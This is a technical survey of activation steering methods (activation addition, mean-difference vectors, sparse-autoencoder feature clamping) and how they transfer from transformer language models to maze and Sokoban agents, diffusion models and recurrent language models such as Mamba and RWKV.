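# How well language-model steering techniques transfer to other modalities and architectures

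## Steering methods, the linear representation hypothesis and the architectures compared

Activation steering changes a neural network's behavior by editing the intermediate values it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. In 2016, researchers used the same arithmetic to shift image generators along a direction that corresponded to smiling. Work on a maze-playing agent was an early source of the method in its present form, but it became standard on text-only transformers. Researchers have since tried it on game-playing agents, recurrent language models, image generators, vision-language models and robots, and have tried to move steering vectors between trained networks.

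An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at a given layer for a given input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, text arrives as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token position has its own activation at every layer. Each layer computes something from the current activation and adds the result back to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, each activation has 1,600 numbers. Steering depends on the running sum because anything an experimenter adds to it at one layer becomes part of the input to all later layers.

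### Three ways to edit an activation

The simplest edit is activation addition. With h for the activation, v for a fixed vector of the same length and α for a strength, the network continues its computation from

h′ = h + αv

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained the steering vector v from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at a chosen layer, subtracted the second from the first, and added the scaled difference while the model processed a user's text. The model then completed "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at layer 6 of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%. Adding it at later layers worked less well.

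One pair of prompts carries the quirks of those two prompts. The usual remedy is a mean-difference vector, the average activation over examples with some property minus the average over examples without it:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

Averaging cancels whatever varies independently of the property, but not what accompanies the property throughout the examples. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) built its vectors from multiple-choice questions, and it randomised whether the desired answer was "A" or "B" because v might otherwise have encoded the letter.

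Feature clamping starts from a dictionary of directions instead of labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features out of a very large set. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the largest with about 34 million features. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the feature directions in those proportions:

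fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ

Here eᵢ is the encoder's weight vector for feature i, dᵢ is the feature's direction, the b terms are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises the difference between ĥ and h plus a penalty on total feature activity, which kept the average number of active features per token below 300.

To clamp feature i, an experimenter encodes h, sets fᵢ to a chosen value c, decodes, and passes the result on. The match between ĥ and h is imperfect (the three SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance, which may leave as much as a third unexplained), so the usual recipe also adds back the error h − ĥ. Everything except feature i then cancels, and the whole procedure reduces to

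h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

Clamping is activation addition with a strength that depends on the input. Anthropic's *golden gate claude* describes a demonstration in which turning up one feature made the model's replies centre on the Golden Gate Bridge.

A three-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose two cheerful sentences give the activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and two gloomy ones give (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0). The means are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1), so their difference is v = (2, −1, 0). The third coordinate varies between sentences but has the same mean in both groups, so it cancels. Now suppose an SAE has two features, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), encoder weights equal to those directions, and all constants zero. For a new input with activation (1, 2, 3), the encoder gives feature values 1 and 2, the decoder returns (1, 2, 0), and the error is (0, 0, 3). Setting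 the first feature to 5 changes the decoder's output to (5, 2, 0), and adding back the error gives (5, 2, 3).

| Input | Unsteered | Add v, α = 1 | Add v, α = 3 | Clamp first feature to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy sentence | (1, 2, 3) | (3, 1, 3) | (7, −1, 3) | (5, 2, 3) |
| Cheerful sentence | (4, 1, 0) | (6, 0, 0) | (10, −2, 0) | (5, 1, 0) |

Addition pushes both sentences equally far, including the one that needed no push. Clamping moves the first coordinate by 4 in one sentence and by 1 in the other, so both end at the same value. At α = 3, addition raises the first coordinate to 7 and 10, although it was no higher than 4 in any of the four original examples. Later layers then receive activations unlike those in training, which plausibly explains why strongly steered models produce broken text. Clamping to a large enough c would also produce such activations.

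### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the standard explanation for why adding a vector to a model's activations has an intelligible effect. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, which proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. That wording does not specify how many features are represented this way. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are.

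Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, judged the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. The strong form covers every feature, so confirming more directions can't prove it, and a single feature stored in some other way would refute it. Lee and colleagues list several candidates for such a feature. Hardly any result could count against the weak form. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. On that view, success in a language model is not evidence about an image generator, which has to be tested separately.

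The link to steering is clearest in the formalisation that *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers, in which an activation is a sum of concept vectors:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

If this is right, adding more of c₂ produces the activation that the network would have computed had the second concept been more strongly present. The later layers receive only this activation, so behaviour should shift towards that concept while the other terms in the sum stay the same. Steering is a stronger test than a probe (a classifier that predicts the concept from activations), because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. Templeton and colleagues gave much the same reason for steering with their features, noting that a feature could in principle respond consistently to something and still have no function. In one version of the hypothesis, which Lee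 and colleagues attribute to Park and colleagues, a concept counts as linear, in one of three senses, if adding a steering vector modifies it. The accompanying proofs cover only a model's last layer, but most steering is done in the middle layers, where support for the hypothesis comes from experiments.

An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, separates the claim that each feature occupies a single dimension from the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and treats the second as the deeper one. Varying the steering strength α tests part of the second claim. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight language models at five strengths each and found only minor departures from a straight-line response at strengths where the output had not yet degenerated.

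Still, successful steering is weaker evidence for linear representation than it looks. It shows that pushing activations along v is enough to change the behaviour, but the network may store the concept in a more complicated shape that v happens to cut across. Many papers also assume the hypothesis to justify their steering method, so they can't use the method's existence to support the hypothesis. Failed steering is also ambiguous, because the concept may not be linear or the experimenter may have picked the wrong layer, the wrong strength or poor examples.

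### How reliable steering is on text

Steering works unevenly even on text, so uneven results in a new architecture don't show that it failed to transfer. Tan and colleagues tested mean-difference vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets about model behaviour, with two chat models, and measured how steeply the preference for the desired answer rose with α. For every behaviour the slope varied widely between inputs, and in several datasets the preference moved the wrong way on almost half of them. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", even though the examples used to compute the vectors were balanced. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern with seven ways of phrasing the prompts. The effect was positive on average but varied widely, and on individual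 samples it was often the opposite of the one desired.

The reliability of steering is partly predictable. In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) found across 36 datasets that steering was more reliable where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and where activations with and without the behaviour were further apart along v. Braun attributes unreliable steering to the lack of a single direction that approximates the behaviour well. This explanation fits the data, but the data are correlations in one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat.

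Multiple-choice questions are an easy setting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) asked two of Google's Gemma-2 models for free text on 500 concepts. A language model graded each response from 0 to 2, combining how clearly the concept appeared, how relevant the answer was and how fluent it was. Prompting for the concept scored 0.894 on average, LoRA (a light form of fine-tuning) 0.615, mean-difference vectors 0.239 and SAE features 0.165. The SAE score comes from adding feature directions, with clamping tested only in a side experiment. It also depends on which feature is chosen to represent each concept. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled features with a supervised procedure in *Steering LLMs?*, SAE features came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark.

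Newer evaluations put more weight on side effects. Ong and colleagues built mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours and could reliably steer 52, 52 and 47 of them in their three models (70% to 78%). Each successful vector also shifted about 22 to 33 other behaviours. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models. It found no activation-editing method that steered more effectively than the prompting baseline without causing more collateral damage. On the smaller model, mean-difference vectors raised the score for expressing the concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered relevance and fluency by about 0.26 each. Prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. Methods that learn the edit by gradient descent did better than those that use simple averages, and most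 methods caused more damage at higher steering strengths.

Related techniques are uneven too. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models and found no improvement in many of those models. All this evidence comes from open-weight models, mostly small ones. On text, a mean-difference vector moves most behaviours the right way on average, but it goes wrong on a fair share of individual inputs, reduces output quality somewhat, and usually works less well than a well-written prompt. This is a modest standard against which to judge steering in other modalities and architectures. Steering also has less competition in a network that takes no text, such as a maze-playing agent, because it can't be prompted in words.

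### The other architectures

A policy network chooses an agent's actions by taking an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and assigning a probability to each possible action. Many policy networks are convolutional, meaning that they slide small filters across the image. Their activations are stacks of grids that keep the layout of the screen, so an edit can target one place on the grid, which has no direct equivalent in a language model.

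Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a memory called the recurrent state, sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the input at step t. A transformer's attention layers can draw on every earlier token separately, whereas a purely recurrent network can access earlier tokens only through this state. A single edit to the state can affect every later step, and an edit repeated at each step may accumulate. Modern recurrent language models also have a residual stream running through their layers, so experimenters can add a steering vector to the recurrent state or to the residual stream.

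Diffusion models generate images by running one network many times. Generation starts from random noise. At each denoising timestep the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the sampling procedure removes part of it. The same layer thus produces a different activation at every timestep, on inputs that range from pure static to a nearly finished picture. Most text-to-image models add classifier-free guidance: at each step the network makes one noise estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler combines them as

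ε = ε(without) + w · (ε(with) − ε(without))

where w, usually above 1, sets how closely the image follows the prompt. The formula has the same shape as activation addition, a difference times a strength, but acts on the network's output. It complicates steering, because there are now two passes to edit. If an edit shifts both estimates by δ, the combined estimate moves by δ. If it shifts only the estimate with the prompt, the combined estimate moves by wδ.

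For years, diffusion models typically used a U-Net. Its encoder half shrinks the image representation step by step to a small bottleneck, and its decoder half expands it again. The activations at the bottleneck are called h-space. Skip connections carry encoder features past the bottleneck to the decoder, so an edit at the bottleneck doesn't change those features. A language model's residual stream has no such bypass around an edit, at least at the edited token position.

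Many newer image generators use a diffusion transformer instead. It cuts the image (or a compressed version of it) into patches, treats each patch as a token and passes the tokens through transformer blocks. Like a language model, it has a residual stream and no bottleneck, but it still uses timesteps and guidance.

Vision-language models answer questions about images. An image encoder turns the image into a set of vectors, and a projector, often just a few layers, converts those into inputs for a language model. These inputs occupy positions in the residual stream alongside the words. The architecture does not settle whether a vector computed from text alone has the same effect at image positions as it does at word positions, and the question remains open. Some robot policies build on these models and produce movements instead of sentences.

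Moving a steering vector between two separately trained networks also requires a map between their activation spaces, because coordinate 17 in one has no relation to coordinate 17 in the other, and the spaces may have different numbers of dimensions. The natural baseline for the mapped vector is one computed directly in the target network.

### Questions for every case

In language models, choosing where to add a steering vector is mostly a matter of choosing a layer. Middle layers tend to work best, and Ong and colleagues used layer 16 of 34, 22 of 48 and 13 of 28. Other architectures also require a choice of component, such as between the recurrent state and the residual stream, or between the bottleneck and the attention layers.

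Researchers must also decide whether to use one vector at all positions and steps. Their choices differ even for text. Turner and colleagues added their vector at some token positions, Tan and colleagues at the last one only, and Ong and colleagues at every token of the prompt and the reply. In a diffusion model, researchers must make the same decision for the timesteps.

Comparing a steering vector with a random one shows whether an effect depends on the vector's direction or only on disturbing the model. In the experiments by Ong and colleagues, random directions changed the graded scores by about 0.007 points, while a typical significant side effect of a real vector was 0.20 to 0.25 points. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), however, one random direction moved the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The real direction still differed from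 it by 18 to 34 points, depending on the strength and sign of the push. Tuning can also improve a random vector's results. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) searched over layers, strengths and positions for both real and random vectors, and the real ones scored only 0.19 to 1.29 points higher on a reading-inference task. On mathematics problems, the real vectors scored 65.87 and random vectors of the same length scored 62.43. A steering success is hard to interpret without a random control that has equal length and equal tuning.

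Finally, steering can change behaviours other than the one targeted, and similarity between vectors is a poor guide to these side effects. Ong and colleagues found that it explained at most 23% of them, and that in 18% to 26% of the pairs where each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Researchers therefore have to measure side effects, and the right measure depends on the network: fluency for a chatbot, whether an edited portrait still shows the same person, or whether a robot still completes its task.

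## Two game-playing agents, one convolutional and one recurrent

Steering is easy to check in a game, because an observer can see whether the agent goes where the edit should have sent it. The most detailed evidence on steering game-playing networks comes from two small networks. One navigates mazes and computes each move from the current screen alone. The other plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and carries a recurrent state from one move to the next.

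### Channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained by reinforcement learning. The network takes an image of a maze as input and chooses whether to move in one of four directions or stand still. In training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. It reached the cheese 71% of the time in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. Mini and colleagues took many of their measurements at the square where the routes diverge, which they call the decision square.

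They edited a layer about halfway through the network. Its activation has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze, for a total of 32,768 numbers. They moved the cheese around, looked at the grids, and found 11 channels with high values near the cheese, wherever it was.

A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting the agent's choices, so the researchers tested for an effect by running the network on one maze while replacing the 11 channels' values with those recorded in another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, this swap should redirect the agent when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze and change nothing when it is in the same place. In 200 mazes, the most probable action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The changes with matching locations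 suggest that the channels also carry some other information.

A second version of the test, on 30 mazes, averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square. Giving the 11 channels values from arbitrary mazes changed the probabilities by 1.26%, while values from mazes with the cheese in the same position changed them by 0.88%. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so those channels showed no sign of tracking the cheese. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap for the original 11 channels is smaller than they would expect if those channels carried only the cheese's position.

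### One activation out of 32,768

The simplest edit changed a single number. In channel 55, one of the 11, the researchers set the value at the grid position matching a chosen maze square to +5.5, a strength they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent then often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This amounts to feature clamping without a sparse autoencoder, because the network's own channel serves as the feature.

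To measure control over the whole maze, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed a normalised path probability:

P = (π(a₁) · π(a₂) · … · π(aₙ))^(1/n)

Here π(aᵢ) is the probability that the edited network assigns to the i-th move on the shortest path to the target, so P is a typical probability per step. P averaged 0.647 over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes for the edit to channel 55. Setting one value in each of the 11 channels to +1.0 gave 0.695.

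These figures are per-step probabilities, not success rates. An agent that took the right step with probability 0.647 every time would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time, although in both cases it could still arrive after a detour. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese through circuits the researchers did not find. Edits were less effective for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so the agent's trained tendency to head there still limited where the edits could send it.

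### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also used activation addition, with vectors that came from a single pair of inputs, as in the "Love" and "Hate" example. For the cheese vector, they ran the network twice on the same maze with the agent on its starting square:

v = h(maze with cheese) − h(same maze without cheese)

They then subtracted this same vector at every step, wherever the agent was. Across 100 mazes, this substantially reduced the probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector did not change that probability. Subtracting it often produced the same behaviour as deleting the cheese from the image.

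To make the top-right vector, the researchers altered a maze so that a path led to its extreme top-right square, then subtracted the original maze's activation from the altered maze's. Adding this vector made the agent more likely to head for the top-right corner, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to do so. The other strengths they tried made no appreciable difference for either vector.

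It surprised Mini and colleagues that subtracting the top-right vector did nothing, but the arithmetic suggests a reason why each vector works with only one sign. On the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector gives

h(with cheese) − v = h(without cheese)

which is exactly what the network computes for a maze without cheese. Adding it gives 2h(with cheese) − h(without cheese), which need not match any maze. In the same way, adding the top-right vector produces roughly the activation for the altered maze, and subtracting it leads away from both mazes. The sign that works thus replaces one realistic activation with another, and the sign that fails extrapolates beyond the pair. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a priority for reaching the corner, which the top-right vector increases. If that priority were a simple linear dial, subtraction should have lowered it.

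A cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. The top-right vector often transfers, presumably because the corner is in the same place in every maze. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector combined their effects in the example the researchers show. The researchers judged transfer by inspecting individual mazes, and they report no comparison with random vectors of equal length.

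### Planned moves in a Sokoban network

The second agent plays Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable, and good play requires looking ahead. The agent uses the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) architecture, which combines convolution with recurrence. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer version in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Each layer has a cell state, a memory laid out as an 8 × 8 grid like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network updates these memories three times before each move, and each update is called a tick.

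Bush and colleagues tested whether the cell state contains the agent's future moves. For each square they defined two properties: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each property has five possible values, the four directions and NEVER. A linear probe computes a score for each value k from the 32 numbers g at that square:

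score(k) = wₖ · g

The probe predicts the value with the highest score. It has only 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five values, and uses the same ones at every square. It did far better than a probe that received the raw board. Giving the first probe the eight neighbouring squares as well barely helped, so the information about a square is stored at the matching position in memory. The predicted arrows tend to join up into routes from boxes to targets, and they become more accurate when the researchers make the agent wait a few steps before its first move.

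To change the plan, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weight vectors to the memory:

g′ = g + wₖ

They did this in levels with a short and a long route, where the unedited agent takes the short one. At every step they added the NEVER vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route until the agent (or the box) had moved past it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so an agent that wandered off counted as a failure. They used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route, and built each set from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. The control used randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length.

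| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained directions clearly matter, but the random ones did better than one might expect. Their results also varied widely. For the agent's route, the standard deviation over five random probes was between 33 and 38 percentage points, which is close to or larger than the average. Some random directions must therefore have diverted the agent in a large share of levels. The experimenter's choice of squares may partly explain this, since any large disturbance along the short route could make that route less attractive.

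The same method can also improve play. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor, and the agent fails all of them unless it gets extra time before moving. When they added probe directions to the network's memory at every tick until the agent had moved the critical box, it solved levels it otherwise failed. The best layer depended on the edit. In layer 2, a direction representing the agent's future move into the corridor worked well, but a direction for the box did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, the box direction was more effective than the agent direction.

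### Harder levels and path channels

Hand-built levels with two clear routes are a favourable setting. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on standard levels of the highest difficulty, using a DRC network of their own with the same three layers and three ticks. They report that these levels required a more precise edit than plain addition. With p for a probe direction and α for the desired score, it is

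h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p · h)

The edit raises the probe's score to α if it is below α and otherwise leaves the activation alone. For example, suppose the probe is p = (2, 0), the activation is h = (1, 3) and α = 10. The edit changes h to (5, 3), which raises the score from 2 to 10. Plain addition of p would give (3, 3) and a score of 6. The researchers also set the scores of the competing directions to zero. In this respect the method is closer to feature clamping than to activation addition.

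Even so, edits with the box probe changed the move as intended in only 49.3% of cases, and edits with the agent probe in 7.1%. Some edits failed because the requested move would have ruined the level, for example by pushing a box against a wall from which the agent would later have to retrieve it. When Taufeeque and colleagues counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the rates rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. The agent probe had predicted future moves fairly well, but this gave little indication of how well it would steer. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.3%, against 86.4% for the box probe.

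Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the gap to the probes. They inspected all 96 channels of the same network's hidden state, the output each layer computes from its cell state, and labelled most of them by hand. In 20 channels, a high value at a square means the agent will push a box off that square in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the agent's steps, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous update reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

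Editing the box channels directly produced an alternative move in 86.3% of cases, and editing the agent channels did so in 53.2%. The corresponding figures for probes were 82.5% and 20.7%. The researchers argue that a probe gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan as well as to those that carry it. The advantage for boxes is small enough to be uncertain. The comparison is also inexact, because the probe figures match those from the earlier tests on the hardest levels, whereas the 2025 experiments used medium-difficulty levels by default. The gap for the agent's moves is much larger and is better evidence for the argument. Editing a further group of four channels reached 99.7%, but these hold the next action just before the output layers read it, so editing them is almost the same as choosing the action by hand.

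Sparse autoencoders added little in this network. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained them on the hidden state in the 2024 work, every interpretable feature they identified was already present in a single channel. The autoencoder's features for predicting the next action also scored 5.9 points lower in F1, on average, than the channels did. Researchers could find useful directions in this network by looking at the grids, as they could with channel 55 in the maze agent.

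### When an edit must act, and what overwrites it

The maze network keeps nothing between moves, so its edits have to be present at every step. In a recurrent network, whether a single edit persists depends on how the memory updates. For the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed in 2025, the central equations are

c(new) = f × c(old) + i × j

h(new) = o × tanh(c(new))

where c is the cell state, h is the hidden state, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The gates f, i, j and o are values that the network computes afresh at each tick from the screen and the hidden states. The forget gate f lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old cell state survives. Suppose someone adds δ to the cell state once, and f is 0.5. After three ticks, or one move, only δ/8 remains by this path. The edit can last longer if it changes the hidden state, which feeds into all the gates at the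 next tick.

In this network the hidden state was the more important memory. At the first tick of every move, the researchers replaced the old cell state with its average, and performance fell by about 21%. When they did the same to the hidden state, the agent could not solve any level. If Bush and colleagues' network works similarly, their edits to the cell state acted mainly through the hidden state computed from it.

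After the agent makes a planned move, filters that respond to its new position erase that move from the path channels. When a route runs into a wall, negative values spread back along the route and erase it. At each square, the channels for different directions suppress one another, so usually only the strongest remains. An imposed route therefore has to compete with routes the network builds itself.

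In three small experiments, edits to the agent's plan sometimes lasted after the intervention stopped and sometimes did not. In an almost empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used the box probe to impose a roundabout route for four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped at the fifth step, the agent switched to a shorter path. In another level, with two equally good routes, an edit at the first step was enough to make the agent commit to one of them. In their 2025 work, they wrote two partly finished routes into the hidden state before the first move, one of 13 squares and one of 7. The agent took the longer route when each was missing two squares, but the shorter route when the longer one was missing three and the shorter one two.

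The network thus tends to keep an imposed plan if its own updates can complete the plan before a competing one takes over, and to replace it otherwise. These examples come from single hand-built levels, but the 2024 paper reports that in most cases the network replaced a suboptimal plan with a better one once the edits stopped. The paper also examined a network without recurrence, in which a probe could read future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%. That network recomputes its plan from scratch at every move, so an edit would have to be repeated each time, as in the maze.

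The choice of squares matters as well as the timing. Bush and colleagues edited between zero and three squares at the start of the long route. Editing extra squares helped at low strength and hurt at high strength, probably because the combined edits pushed the memory too far from its usual values. Leaving out the NEVER vectors on the short route reduced success, much more for the agent's route than for a box's. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that some of their edits failed because they changed only the current square and left contradictory information at the others.

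### A vector for one layout and a direction for any square

A cheese vector has 32,768 entries, which encode both the pattern across channels that marks cheese and the cheese's location. A probe direction for Sokoban has 32 entries and encodes only a pattern across channels, so the experimenter chooses the square where it is applied. The direction works anywhere on the board because a convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, and the same pattern can therefore have the same meaning wherever it occurs. The edit to channel 55 also relies on this property, which is why it could target any square while the cheese vector was tied to one neighbourhood.

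The distinction also matters for mean-difference vectors. Averaging cheese vectors over mazes with the cheese in different places would spread the pattern across the grid and weaken it. One would first have to shift each grid so that the cheese lined up. This problem hardly arises for the top-right vector, because the corner does not move.

Reusable directions still require some setup. Someone has to know which squares to edit, and Bush and colleagues marked the short and long routes in every level design by hand. Many of the path channels that Taufeeque and colleagues found are displaced from the board by a square or two, so they had to estimate the offset for each channel. The representation itself seems to be stable across training runs. The 2025 work found path channels of the same kind in four more networks trained from different random starting points. The layout of the plan is therefore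 reproducible, but this doesn't mean that channel numbers or vectors carry over between networks.

### Other reinforcement-learning policies

Few steering experiments on other reinforcement-learning policies appear to have been published, and several of the recent ones use something more elaborate than a fixed vector. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a simple navigation task, a grid with two routes to a goal. The policy learns only to reach the goal, and the experimenters add a preference for one route afterwards. Their mean-difference baseline is the average activation on successful trips along the preferred route minus the average on successful trips along the other. Every step of a trip gets the same label, and the two routes cross different squares, so the difference probably mixes a preference for the route with information about position. The paper's proposed alternative uses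 one policy-gradient update to fit offsets for two layers, based on the behaviour the offsets should produce rather than a contrast between recorded activations.

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders to game-playing agents, chiefly to interpret them. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains one on the embeddings from which an agent chooses its actions, and compares the resulting features with human concepts such as the shape the agent selects and the bucket it chooses for that shape. To keep the features relevant to behaviour, the training also requires them to predict the agent's action scores.

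Researchers have also tested steering in robotics. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) includes a mean-difference baseline built from successful and failed attempts by robot policies. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) leaves the controller of a group of robots unchanged and trains a second policy to edit selected sparse-autoencoder features at each time step. The second policy receives information about the robots' current situation, so its edits can change as they move, but it never issues motor commands.

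## Recurrent language models and the choice between residual stream and memory state

The Sokoban network's memory has the same layout as the board, so an experimenter can pick which square to edit. Recurrent language models also carry a memory from one token to the next, but no part of it corresponds to a location. The experimenter instead chooses whether to edit this memory or, as in a transformer, the residual stream. Most of the evidence comes from Mamba and RWKV, two families of open language models that predict text about as well as transformers of the same size.

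### Where a vector can go

Mamba has the same kind of residual stream as a transformer. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, describe how its layers bring in information from earlier tokens without attention. They use a short convolution over neighbouring tokens and a recurrent state, which each layer updates as

sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜsₜ + Dₜxₜ

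Here xₜ is the layer's input for the current token, and yₜ is the output it passes on towards the residual stream. A controls how much of the old state is kept, B controls what is added to the state from the current token, C controls what is read from the state, and D controls what passes from input to output without going through the state. Each layer has its own state, which stays the same size regardless of the text's length. RWKV uses a different update but also combines a residual stream with a fixed-size state.

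A vector added to the residual stream at one token affects later tokens only if some layer writes it into its memory. A vector δ added to the state skips that step. After k more tokens, the state still contains

Aₜ₊ₖ · … · Aₜ₊₁ · δ

If A multiplies a coordinate of the memory state by 0.9 at each token, 12% of an edit δ to that coordinate remains after 20 tokens. At 0.99, 82% remains. If the edit is repeated at every token, it accumulates, and at 0.9 the total approaches 10δ. The same nominal strength can therefore have very different effects in the residual stream and the memory state.

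Researchers steered the memory of recurrent networks before Mamba existed. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) describes work from 2019 in which Subramani and colleagues steered an LSTM, an earlier kind of recurrent network. They added the same vector to both parts of its memory at every time step, and optimised the vector to make a chosen sentence as probable as possible. The vector's information faded more slowly than it would have if they had added it only once.

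Sen Sharma and colleagues also gave reason to expect that residual-stream methods would work on Mamba. They compared its 2.8-billion-parameter version with Pythia, a transformer of the same size, on recalling facts such as which sport Michael Jordan played. By copying activations from one run into another, they found that recall in both networks depended on the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and on the later layers at the end of the prompt. They also replaced the computation from subject to answer with a single linear map, which recovered more than half of the facts for only 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia, so the two were about equally linear on this measure.

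Researchers can cut the attention link between two chosen tokens in a transformer, but this method did not fully transfer to Mamba. There, Sen Sharma and colleagues could only block a token's information from reaching all later tokens at once.

### Mean-difference vectors in Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) reported the first direct test of steering recurrent language models in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* They used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction or change), hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal. For each behaviour, they computed two mean-difference vectors at the position of the answer letter, one from the residual stream and one from the memory state.

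The fairest comparison is between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM 3B, a transformer, because both were trained on the same text and Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned both on the same chat data. With residual-stream vectors, the largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 for Mamba (survival instinct) and 0.2 for BTLM (hallucination). Mamba's response was somewhat smaller for many of the behaviours. Steering barely changed sycophancy in either model, so the weak result in Mamba is not evidence of a failure to transfer.

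The larger pair was RWKV-v5 7B and the transformer Llama-2 7B. Steering had smaller effects on RWKV, especially for sycophancy and refusal, but they were steadier. The effects on Llama-2 were larger but did not always grow with the strength of the vector. Steering worked best at the middle layers in all the models.

These numbers are probably somewhat inflated. For each steering strength, Paulo and colleagues reported the layer that moved the behaviour furthest in the desired direction, so even a useless vector would tend to show a small effect. They also reported no random-vector baseline. However, they selected layers this way for all four models, so the selection distorts the comparison between architectures less than the absolute figures.

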